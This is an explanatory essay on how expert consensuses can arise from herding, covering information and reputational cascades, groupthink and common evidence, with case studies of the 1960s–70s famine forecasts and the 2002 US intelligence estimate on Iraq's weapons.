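# Expert consensuses later judged to be herding, and how to check a consensus for it

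## What herding among experts is, and six signs to look for

Experts herd when they move towards the view of other experts further than their own evidence warrants. Economists also use the word more broadly, for any run of people who end up acting alike, whatever their reasons. The narrower sense matters because most people must take expert opinion on trust, and they do so partly by counting how many experts agree. A hundred experts who agree may supply a hundred pieces of evidence, or only one if ninety-nine of them took their view from the hundredth, and the two situations can look the same from outside.

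Critics have since blamed herding for several expert consensuses they consider failures: the forecasts of mass famine from overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, the 2002 intelligence judgment that Iraq held banned weapons, the advice on dietary fat and heart disease, economists' confidence before the 2008 crisis, and the long neglect of neural networks, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). Both sides now accuse each other of herding over AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss, caused by advanced AI. Sceptics say that a small, close-knit community talked itself into the worry. Those who are worried say that others still dismiss the risk because taking it seriously has hurt researchers' reputations and cost companies money.

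### Four ways experts come to agree

In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their private signals (the evidence each person holds before learning what others think) because earlier choices seem to outweigh them. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the example of a waste dump. Ames appears to believe that the dump is dangerous. Barr, who would otherwise have had serious reservations, believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have laughed at the idea, but now has to take into account that two people believe it. By the time the question reaches Entin, he reasons that all his friends cannot be wrong. They are all sincere, so if a cascade produced a consensus, private opinions should match public ones. The earliest opinions should also have decided the outcome, and people should readily change their minds when new evidence turns up.

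A reputational cascade is agreement that grows because people who disagree openly risk losing standing, money or their careers. Kuran and Sunstein compare approval to a subsidy and disapproval to a tax. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still hint at danger, so as not to look "weak on the environment" if opinion later turns. The signs would probably include a gap between what people say in public and what they would say in a secret ballot, and statements that change with the audience. There may also be some holdouts. *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (Neill, 2005) models cases with mild social pressure, in which people weigh their own preference against the size of the majority. A visible minority then keeps others from joining the majority, and conformity usually stays partial. Kuran and Sunstein think that informational and reputational cascades normally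 reinforce each other and that purely informational ones are the exception, so a historian should not expect to find either kind alone.

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term for a cohesive group's failure to question its shared premises. His main case was the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles that President Kennedy approved in 1961. Janis listed eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, collective rationalisation, unquestioned belief in the group's morality, stereotypes of the enemy, pressure on doubters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. He distinguished groupthink from fear of punishment. On his account, members of a close group absorb its norms so thoroughly that they stop thinking critically without deciding to. He expected this effect to grow as the group gets closer,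 and the fear of speaking out to shrink.

Janis's main example of a silenced doubter fits his theory badly. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy adviser, set out strong objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum and then kept largely quiet in the meetings. At a party, Robert Kennedy told him that the president had made up his mind. Schlesinger had doubts and found them awkward to voice, which looks more like reputational pressure than like suppressing the doubts themselves. The theory has also done poorly in experiments. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a test by Won-Woo Park of 23 of its predictions, in which two held up and seven of the relationships ran significantly the opposite way. Aldag also points out that Janis meant the idea for small groups under extreme stress. An academic discipline is spread over hundreds of universities, so groupthink at most describes what happens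 in some of its committee rooms.

Experts can also agree without paying attention to one another, because many of them have the same information, called common evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if each juror is right more often than not, and jurors err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same exhibits. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors doesn't correct the error. In their model, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches, at best, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence would mislead even an ideal reader in one case out of five, a thousand competent jurors will still reach the wrong verdict in about one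 case out of five.

Nobody in that jury has herded, since each juror went exactly as far as the evidence warranted. Yet an onlooker who counts the thousand votes separately makes the same mistake as one who counts Ames's friends separately. Shared errors don't prove copying. Dietrich and List note that an observer who knows a defendant is guilty, and has watched ten jurors vote to acquit, should expect the eleventh to acquit too. If experts are relying on common evidence, those who have had no contact should still agree, and the consensus should move when new evidence arrives but not when more experts are consulted. In practice, distinguishing common evidence from copying takes laboratory or statistical tests.

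### How often a cascade goes wrong

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Experts take turns answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the outset. Each expert has a private signal that is right 60% of the time, and hears the earlier experts' answers but not their reasons. Each gives whichever answer is more likely to be right, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

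Suppose the right answer is yes. Ann speaks first and has only her own signal, so she says yes with probability 0.6. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her answer. He repeats her answer if his own signal matches hers, and tosses the coin if it doesn't, because the two signals cancel out. If Ann and Bob have both said yes, Carol should say yes whatever her own signal is, because Ann's signal was certainly yes and Bob's probably was, and together they outweigh one contrary signal. Dan therefore learns nothing about Carol's signal from her answer, so he is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him.

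The chances after two speakers are:

- a correct cascade has started: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48
- a wrong cascade has started: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28
- no cascade has started: (0.6 × 0.4 × ½) + (0.4 × 0.6 × ½) = 0.24

If Ann and Bob disagree, their verdicts cancel and Carol is in the position Ann was in. Each further pair of speakers multiplies the chance that no cascade has started by 0.24, so after ten people it is below one in a thousand. Nearly every sequence therefore ends in a cascade. The odds that the cascade is right are 48 to 28, so about 63% of cascades are right and 37% are wrong. For signals of any accuracy *p*, the share of correct cascades is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

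An expert working alone would have been right 60% of the time, so listening to earlier speakers added only about three percentage points. If the same hundred people had written down their signals before anyone spoke, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, because it would have used the information that was lost when they spoke in turn.

For an outsider, Ann's yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). Bob's multiplies them by only about 1.14, because he would quite often have echoed her even if she were wrong. Carol's yes and every yes after hers leave the odds unchanged. A hundred unanimous experts have therefore moved the odds from even to 12 to 7, about as far as one and a third independent experts would have. Dependence comes in degrees, since Bob's opinion leaned on Ann's and still added something. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues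 more broadly that it is a mistake to treat opinions as worthless to an outsider simply because they are not independent.

The 37% figure assumes that Bob tosses a coin when his own signal conflicts with the first verdict. If he follows his own signal instead, the first two verdicts both carry full information, which helps everyone who comes later, and the share of wrong cascades drops to about 31%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) considers a first speaker who is slightly better informed than the rest, say right 61% of the time. Bob then has reason to always follow her, so the whole consensus rests on her signal, and his deference lowers its accuracy from 63% to 61%. The same survey cites the Talmud's account of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority.

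The model depends mainly on the assumption that people hear each other's verdicts but not their reasons. When everyone can see everyone else's signals, shared knowledge keeps growing and the crowd eventually settles on the right answer. Finely graded answers also help, because a stated probability usually reveals some of what the speaker saw, whereas a yes or no can hide it. Scientists who read one another's data are therefore in a rather different position from Ann and Bob. The model fits better when experts accept a neighbouring specialty's conclusion without examining the evidence for it, or when panel members announce their votes in turn.

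### Why a cascade breaks easily

The thousandth expert to join a cascade has no more evidence than Carol did. After the first two yeses, the public evidence supports yes with a probability of 63%, and that figure stays the same however many more people say yes. Someone whose private signal points to no still puts the probability of yes at 53%, and so says yes too. If one new public result then points to no, and is exactly as reliable as one person's private signal, the public probability drops to 53%. The next speaker whose private signal points to no puts it at 43% and says no, so people are using their own evidence again and the cascade is over.

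A 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives a possible example. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The researchers also calculated how a small amount of public news affects the chance of a correct cascade. If signals are right 75% of the time, the probability that a correct cascade is under way when the thousandth person decides is 0.81 without public news, and 0.98 if an average of ten further signals become public along the way.

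The news can come from ordinary members of the crowd rather than an authority. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, studied a crowd in which a few people ignore everyone else and report their own signal. Later speakers know how common these independent people are, but not who they are. The error rate can still fall towards zero as more people speak, and the number of independent people needed grows only with the logarithm of the crowd's size, so most research fields probably have enough of them.

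According to Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992), conformity that rests on sanctions becomes more robust as more people join, while a cascade does not. A mistaken consensus that has survived decades of published contrary results therefore needs some explanation besides a cascade. Penalties for dissent could hold a wrong view in place, as could a habit of explaining away awkward findings, a scarcity of new evidence, or evidence that misleads everyone who reads it. A long-lived consensus may also be right. A sudden collapse does not show that a consensus rested on thin information. It may as easily have rested on fear, since Kuran and Sunstein count the persistence and sudden fall of communism among their examples.

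### The six signs

Outsiders can rarely see each expert's private information, so they usually have to judge an agreement from reports, citations, careers and the treatment of awkward findings. Six features of that record affect how much weight the agreement deserves. The examples from the Bay of Pigs and Pearl Harbor come from Janis; the others are invented.

| Sign | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
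| Shared source | Several apparently separate judgments rest on the same few pieces of evidence, which readers then count more than once | Ten reviews recommend a drug, and all ten rely on one small trial |
| Lost caveats | Uncertainty in an early judgment disappears when later judgments build on it | One report puts a risk at "perhaps 20%, on poor data"; the next report starts from 20% |
| Costly dissent | Experts who disagree openly lose standing, money or career prospects | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to push his objections any further |
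| Neglected contrary results | Findings against the consensus exist, but experts ignore them or explain them away | Told that the Navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Admiral Kimmel made a joke of it |
| Early closure | Experts treat a question as settled before the rival view has had a fair test | Senator Fulbright spoke against the invasion, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
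| Suspicious closeness | Opinions lie nearer to one another than the quality of the evidence would lead one to expect | Ten polls of 1,000 people each should typically span about five points; all ten fall within one |

The signs are evidence of different things. A shared source is a reason to count fewer independent opinions, but not to suspect anyone's motives, since experts can honestly rely on the same evidence. When experts suffer for dissenting, that suggests a reputational cascade, but it is weak evidence that the consensus is false, because a healthy field also makes life hard for people who are persistently and demonstrably wrong. Neglected results and early closure of debate matter most when a consensus has lasted, because they can explain why experts kept believing something after the evidence should have changed their minds.

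A sign counts as a warning only if it was visible before anyone knew the outcome. Without that rule, the signs are useless, because after any failure somebody can find a dissenter who went unheard, and hindsight bias makes the dissenter look more obviously right than anyone could have known at the time. The idea of groupthink has this problem. Aldag notes that writers have blamed groupthink for events including the Salem witch trials, the Challenger disaster, Volkswagen's diesel emissions and the invasion of Iraq, and that on one common reading the word means any group process that precedes a bad result, so every failure confirms it.

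Schlesinger's memorandum passes the test because he wrote it before the landing, but the passage in his memoirs where he reproaches himself for his silence does not. Kimmel's joke is harder to classify. He made it before the attack, but people remember it because of the attack, and nobody has counted the similar jokes that commanders made about warnings that came to nothing.

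## Establishing who agreed on what: the overpopulation forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s

Before looking for any of the six signs, a critic has to say what the experts agreed on, which experts they were, and when they agreed. The overpopulation scare shows why this check comes first. People often cite it as the time the experts predicted mass starvation and got it wrong, and some now bring it up against warnings about AI. But scientists, officials and campaigners were making at least three separate claims:

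- The world's population was growing faster than ever before. This was true.
- Rapid growth would hold back poor countries. Economists disputed this then and still do.
- Mass famine in the 1970s was unavoidable. This was false.

Far more experts believed that population growth would hold back poor countries than believed that famine was unavoidable. A critic who treats the two claims as one can make it seem that the famine forecast, which failed badly, had as much support as the claim about growth.

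### The forecasts and the record

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. McPherson's *Action to Avert the Population-Food Crisis* (1969) quotes their comparison of population growth to a locomotive at full throttle and stagnant farming to a mudslide across the track just around the bend. They wrote that somebody could have stopped the train years earlier, but "Now it is too late." The brothers wanted the United States to ration food aid the way a battlefield hospital rations surgery, and they counted India and Egypt among the countries beyond saving.

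*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) followed in May of the next year. Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist known to his peers for studies of butterflies and flowering plants, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The book opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", though he later admitted in the book that the scale of the famines was difficult to guess. The two specialists he quoted on India were even more cautious. Raymond Ewell thought India could not feed another 200 million people by 1980, but might by 1990 and could by 2000. Louis Bean, an agricultural economist, forecast a range for India's grain harvest for only the next two or three years, and gave odds of two to one on it.

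*The Limits to Growth* (1972) based its forecast on a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the model for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. The team concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that population and industry would then probably fall abruptly. Critics who list this among the failed forecasts of the 1970s are judging it almost half a century before that period ends.

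| Forecast | Due | How firmly stated | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddocks: famine in one poor country after another | 1975 | Inevitable | Several regional famines, no general one |
| Ehrlich: hundreds of millions starve | 1970s | Certain, whatever anyone did | A few million famine deaths |
| Ewell: India cannot feed 200 million more people | 1980 | Firm for 1980, hopeful for later | India added nearly that many, with grain per person about level |
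| Bean: Indian grain harvest of 88 to 96 million tons | About 1970 | Two to one | Right for a year, then about 108 million tons by 1970–71 |
| *The Limits to Growth*: collapse if trends continue | By about 2072 | Conditional | Not yet due |

Famines in the 1970s killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, among other places. According to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, which quotes the research site Our World in Data, famines commonly killed over ten million people a decade until the 1960s, when China's Great Leap Forward caused the deadliest famine in history. The toll has since dropped to about one to two million a decade. These counts are rough, and the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes a "remarkable lapse" in studies of famine deaths between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa.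 But for Ehrlich's figure to be right, researchers would have had to miss about fifty deaths for each one they counted.

Ehrlich predicted that the world's death rate would rise substantially, but it went on falling. That prediction can be checked without defining famine. The definition matters more for his forecast of famine deaths, because malnutrition kills many people outside declared famines. He cited an estimate of three and a half million starvation deaths a year, which would make 35 million in a decade even if nothing got worse.

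World food production has grown faster than population in every decade since the 1960s. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%, while the average number of children per woman has dropped from about five to a little over two. The forecasters were right that the population would keep growing. Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, reports that the world had added four billion people since 1950.

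### Who believed what

No one influential denied that the population was growing at a record rate. The agreement on what growth would do to poor countries was newer, and two groups shared it for different reasons. *Building the Population Bomb* (Merchant, 2021) traces both groups to the 1920s, when natural scientists and statisticians worked from the same data, but the former forecast overpopulation and the latter forecast decline in Europe and North America. By the 1950s and 1960s, natural scientists held that humanity had already exceeded the planet's limits. Demographers, who were social scientists, worried that rapid growth in Asia and Latin America would prevent modernisation. Both groups recommended family planning, and American foundations and the US government paid for it. Merchant thinks population is wrongly blamed for other problems, so her judgment of the consensus is not neutral,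 but her account of who belonged to it draws on archives and interviews with demographers.

The economic argument was roughly that families with many children, and governments with many pupils to teach, spend money that could otherwise have gone into machines, roads and irrigation, so each worker has less equipment and produces less. In 1958 Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover used this reasoning to simulate India's economy and found that lower fertility would make people considerably richer within a generation. Merchant and Grace (2024) write in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* that demographers persuaded heads of state across the poorer countries on the basis of a single simulation study from the 1950s.

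Some economists dissented early. Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that population growth often pushes farmers to adopt more intensive methods, so population affects food supply as well as being limited by it. In 1967 Simon Kuznets compared countries and found no consistent link between faster population growth and slower growth in income per person. His dissent did not stop him from winning the Nobel prize in economics four years later, but neither he nor Boserup had much effect on policy at the time. In 1986 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that slower population growth would help most developing countries, but by less than the earlier alarm had implied, and that a good deal depended on their institutions.

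Opinion on famine was much more divided. McPherson's 1969 survey put the Paddocks at one end and Orville Freeman, the US Secretary of Agriculture, at the other. Freeman thought governments could end hunger, and gave them fifteen to twenty years to bring food and population into balance. Max Millikan and David Hapgood took a position between the two in a book based largely on a six-week conference of 44 experts at MIT. They called for "a gigantic effort" but made no promises about the result. McPherson thought most writers on the subject would agree that an early and massive effort could avert widespread famine, but that they differed over whether anyone would make it. According to a 1968 review of the Paddocks' book in the *Book Reviews* of the American Scientific Affiliation, both the Department of Agriculture and the President's Science Advisory Committee thought a grave food crisis probable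 by the mid-1980s, which was a serious warning but a much weaker claim than that famine was certain by 1975.

According to the same review, the Paddocks said experts had been calm before because demographers were sure that agricultural scientists would find an answer in time, while the agricultural scientists were counting on demographers to slow population growth. If the brothers were right, the earlier complacency also rested on confidence in experts from another field.

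### The Green Revolution, and whether the warnings worked

Food kept up mainly because of the Green Revolution, the spread of new wheat and rice varieties that yield far more when farmers supply enough fertiliser and water. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1971. Population Connection, the campaign group that Ehrlich helped to found as Zero Population Growth, calls the boost in yields unforeseeable, and its size was certainly hard to foresee. But Ehrlich mentioned the new varieties in 1968 as a hopeful sign and said it was too early to judge their potential. McPherson, who discussed them at length a year later, expected them at best to gain time. It was reasonable to doubt an unproven technology, but not to call famine certain while admitting that nobody could yet evaluate the most promising remedy.

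Ehrlich's defenders also say that he meant his warnings to prevent disaster, so the absence of disaster doesn't count against them. This defence works for a conditional warning such as Freeman's, but not for a forecast that hundreds of millions would die whatever anyone did. The warnings also came too late to explain why the famine didn't happen. Norman Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India was already importing the seed in bulk in 1966, before either alarming book appeared. Birth control couldn't have made the difference so quickly either, because a child whose birth a programme prevented in 1969 would have been only six in 1975, and small children eat little. Older and milder worries about hunger deserve some credit, since they helped persuade the Rockefeller and Ford foundations to pay for crop research. If Washington had followed the Paddocks' advice and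 cut off food aid to India, famine would have been more likely.

### The bet of 1980

The economist Julian Simon became the best-known critic of the alarm, but he was not an early one. In the late 1960s he still thought population growth was a serious problem, and his main books against that view appeared in 1977 and 1981. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to name any raw materials whose price would rise.

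Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put a notional $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in September 1990, after inflation, and they would pay it if the basket cost less. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) records that all five metals fell in price. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon had proposed a stake of $10,000, and Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* points out that by reducing it he saved his opponents more than $5,000.

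Simon was also lucky in the decade the bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, and Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods. But most of those periods overlap, so they provide only about ten separate decades of evidence. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately over whole decades and found a roughly even split. It also noted that prices had barely changed in more than a century, although annual copper production had risen fortyfold. Those stable prices are closer to Simon's view that people respond to scarcity than to Ehrlich's expectation of steep rises.

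The prices of metals such as tungsten do not bear directly on famine. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004 that included higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and fewer species. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) reports that Simon refused because he thought the trends too disconnected from human welfare, so by then the two men disagreed about what would count as being wrong.

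### What governments did

In 1966 President Johnson sent wheat to India on condition that the country step up its family planning, which *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* describes as already vigorous. India had run a national programme since 1952. In June 1975, Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Officials received sterilisation quotas, and in some states people who refused could lose pay, ration cards or housing. Doctors carried out about eight million sterilisations in 1976–77, roughly three times as many as the year before. Resentment of the campaign helped defeat Gandhi in the election of March 1977.

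The forecast of certain famine was only one cause of this. Indian planners and foreign lenders also believed that population growth kept India poor, and that belief was enough to justify the programme. But Ehrlich had called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and for American pressure on other countries to adopt it. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says that his emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich considered that he might be wrong and concluded that people would still be better off for having acted. He left out the harm done by compulsion, which fell mainly on the poor.

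### What an observer could have seen by 1970

The public alarm was partly separate from expert opinion. The Spectator's *Shorter notices* (May 1968) already placed the Paddocks in "a small army of professional gloom-spreaders". Ehrlich's publisher printed his book three times in 1968 and seven times in 1969, so demand was growing just as some agricultural experts were becoming more hopeful. An early review of *Population, Resources, Environment*, the textbook Ehrlich wrote next with his wife Anne, accused it of "Madison Avenue methods".

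A close reader of *The Population Bomb* could have found lost caveats, since the prologue stated Ewell's "maybe" and Bean's two-to-one odds as a certainty. The reader could also have found early closure, because Ehrlich declared the battle lost while the new crops were still being tested. But these were faults in a popular book, and we can learn little from them about the experts as a body. McPherson's survey shows that the experts' views on famine were not suspiciously close.

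The agreement that population growth would hold back poor countries looks more like herding. It relied heavily on a shared source, and Kuznets's contrary result had been in print since 1967. Many demographers treated the economic question as settled and had moved on to how to get women to use contraceptives. The evidence that dissent was costly is mixed. Merchant and Grace report that demographers criticised the environmental alarm at their own meetings in 1949, 1968 and 1970 but rarely in public, because the alarm won support for their family planning work. If they are right, demographers kept quiet more to keep that support than from fear of punishment, though anyone could read Coale's criticism in his presidential address. So by 1970 the signs of herding among experts were weakest for the claim about famine, which proved completely wrong, and clearest for the claim about poverty, which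 economists still partly defend.

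## Tracing judgments to their sources: Iraq's weapons in 2002

Once a critic knows who agreed on what, the next step is to take one sentence of the consensus and trace it back, document by document, to something a person saw, heard or measured. The critic counts the separate starting points and notes how the wording changes from one document to the next. Outsiders can rarely do this, because the papers are private or nobody kept them. The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 is an exception, because investigators later read many of the secret files behind it.

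In the Estimate, the American intelligence agencies jointly told the president and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American and British forces invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stocks of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical ones and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. The 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, concluded that the agencies were right about little except that some of Iraq's missiles flew further than the United Nations (UN) allowed.

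### Nineteen days

National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgments, typically take three to six months, but the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took less than three weeks. Senators who were about to debate a war asked for it that September. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the timetable. Work began on 12 September. Four officials divided up the subjects and, because time was short, drew language from papers the agencies had already written. They sent out a first draft on 23 September and spent 25 September reviewing it with analysts. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October.

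The Estimate built on twelve earlier joint papers, so a reader who had seen several of them could easily have counted the same evidence more than once. The WMD Commission noticed this effect in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

Outside experts normally review an Estimate, but nobody consulted them this time. The vice chairman of the council that manages Estimates told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "all you could have called in is an amen chorus", because "there was nobody out there with different views". Yet Energy Department officials told the same committee that the vast majority of their nuclear experts, including those at the national laboratories, rejected the CIA's reading of the main nuclear evidence. The rush does not explain everything, because many analysts said more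 time would have improved the wording but not changed their conclusions.

For the weapons part of the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry, its staff interviewed over 160 people and read over 20,000 pages, comparing each judgment with the reports it was based on. They tried to disregard what searchers had found since the war and consider only what the analysts had seen. In October 2003 they asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted these judgments. The agencies replied that they were working on the request, and said in the same letter that they had found six more volumes supporting their original case.

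The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agencies shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Officers who gathered intelligence had instructions to find out where the weapons were, but not whether they existed. Analysts tended to assume that Iraqis who denied having weapons were lying or ignorant. The agencies did not use their procedures for challenging an assumption, such as appointing a team to argue the opposite. The committee called this groupthink, which stretches Janis's term to cover a dozen or so agencies that often withheld information from one another.

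Its other main finding was that the Estimate had lost caveats through "layering", its term for basing one judgment on another. The judgments about chemical weapons started from the presence of a type of tanker truck that might indicate work with chemical or biological weapons. Analysts inferred from the truck that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From those movements, they inferred that Iraq was making the weapons again and had stockpiled up to 500 tons, much of it in the past year. Suppose each of these three inferences had a 70% chance of being sound, given the one before. The chance that all three were sound would then have been 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but someone who read only the last judgment would not have known that it depended on the others.

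### Biological weapons: back to Curveball

The agencies had always written that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in the October 2002 Estimate they wrote that it did. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the biggest reason for the change was a set of reports that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile factories on trucks and rail cars. The Estimate attributed this information to "multiple" sources.

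Most of the detail came from one of the four sources, an Iraqi defector known to the agencies as Curveball. He said he was an engineer who had worked on seven mobile units, and the Senate Intelligence Committee received 112 reports of his interviews. A second defector had supplied one report, about mobile laboratories for research, not production. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had warned in May 2002 that some of this second defector's information was "pure fabrication", but the Estimate still cited him. An asylum seeker had also supplied one report, which nobody had evaluated. Censors removed most of what the committee wrote about the fourth source. A biological weapons analyst at the State Department said that without Curveball, one could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive for building mobile factories and was trying to buy suitable parts.

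The Americans did not control access to Curveball. He spoke English and Arabic to German intelligence officers, who translated his answers into German, and US military officers translated them back into English. Analysts then searched satellite photographs for the sites he had described. They found the buildings and took this as corroboration, although they could see no mobile factories there. Only one American intelligence official met Curveball before the war, in May 2000, when Curveball had a terrible hangover.

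In December 2000 the agencies still told readers that their evidence of large-scale production came from "a single source", and that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they had dropped that caveat. On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell was to present the claim about mobile factories to the UN Security Council, the official who had met Curveball read a draft of the speech. He wrote to a CIA manager that Curveball's handlers were having serious problems with him and were trying to determine whether he was who he said he was. The manager offered to discuss it, but replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say".

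Powell told the Security Council that his source had been present while the factories were making germ agents. Five senior German intelligence officials later told the reporters Drogin and Goetz that Curveball had never claimed to have made such weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that they had warned the Americans of this. The officials spoke after the failure, when they had good reason to distance themselves from it, but the message of 4 February shows that doubts about Curveball had reached the CIA before the war. The WMD Commission concluded that he had made up his story.

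### The nuclear programme: back to the aluminium tubes

The judgment about Iraq's nuclear programme can be traced to 2001, when American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. On 10 April the CIA wrote that such tubes had little use except in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. One centrifuge specialist had done most of the work behind this assessment. On 11 April Energy Department analysts objected that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely to be for conventional weapons. By 9 May they had identified the weapon, an 81-millimetre rocket for which Iraq had been buying similar tubes since the 1980s.

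The CIA wrote in July 2001 that the tubes matched a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The Senate Intelligence Committee set out the measurements:

| | Length | Inner diameter | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared to inspectors in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Zippe's most similar centrifuge | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 1 mm |

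Over the following year the CIA wrote at least nine more papers about the tubes without adding any new support for its view. Most went only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not check them. The theory still gained supporters. The Defense Intelligence Agency found the CIA's presentation "very compelling" and repeated its wrong figure for the thickness of Zippe's tubes. The Army's experts on ground weapons advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets, but their analyst had not read the Energy Department's papers and did not know that the Italian rocket Iraq was copying used the same alloy and dimensions as the tubes. In September 2002 the CIA gave a team of contractors its own material, and they endorsed its view a day later. When the Senate Intelligence Committee asked why the CIA had not invited the Energy Department to help test the tubes, an analyst said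 the CIA was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

The Estimate attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies". That count included two agencies that collect intercepted messages and satellite images but do not weigh all the evidence. The four that do were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not. The Estimate favored the first view over that of the government's nuclear experts.

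Both dissenters put their objections into the Estimate. The State Department's bureau went further, writing that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme, and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Its analysts had pointed to purchases of magnets, Saddam Hussein's meetings with nuclear scientists and a reported attempt to buy uranium from Niger. None of this was strong evidence. The magnets were probably for missiles, and the documents behind the Niger story turned out to be forgeries. So three of the four agencies agreed on the conclusion, but one of them, the Energy Department, did not believe the main argument for it.

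### Where the caveats fell away

The agencies published a shorter, public version of the Estimate in the same month. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared it with the secret text and with earlier papers, and could see where statements of uncertainty had disappeared.

| Subject | Earlier papers | Secret Estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ-weapons programme | "Some aspects" active; most elements "probably" larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | "We judge" that all key aspects are active and most elements larger | All key aspects are active and most elements larger |
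| Chemical stockpile | 100 tons or less | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Aluminium tubes | The CIA and the Energy Department disagree | Most agencies say centrifuges; the dissenting departments explain why not | "Most" specialists say centrifuges; "some" disagree |

Some of this was deliberate. Officials said they did not name dissenting agencies in public documents because Iraq could have used a published doubt as a cover story. They said they left a warning about thin evidence on smallpox out of the Estimate's summary for lack of space. Readers could not know any of this. Air Force intelligence, the leading experts on drones, objected in the secret text to the claim that Iraq was probably developing a drone to spread germ agents, but the public version left the objection out.

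### What the inspectors found, and what it did to confidence

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, so the agencies had about four months to test their judgments. The inspectors found no sign of germ agent production at a vaccine institute that the Estimate had listed as a site for it. At the rocket factory, they counted 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. The CIA had argued that the new tubes were too precisely specified for rockets. An Iraqi engineer explained that his ministry had ordered improvements to the rocket and that tighter specifications were the one change he could make, and the inspectors found paperwork that supported his account. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of any use for the tubes except rockets.

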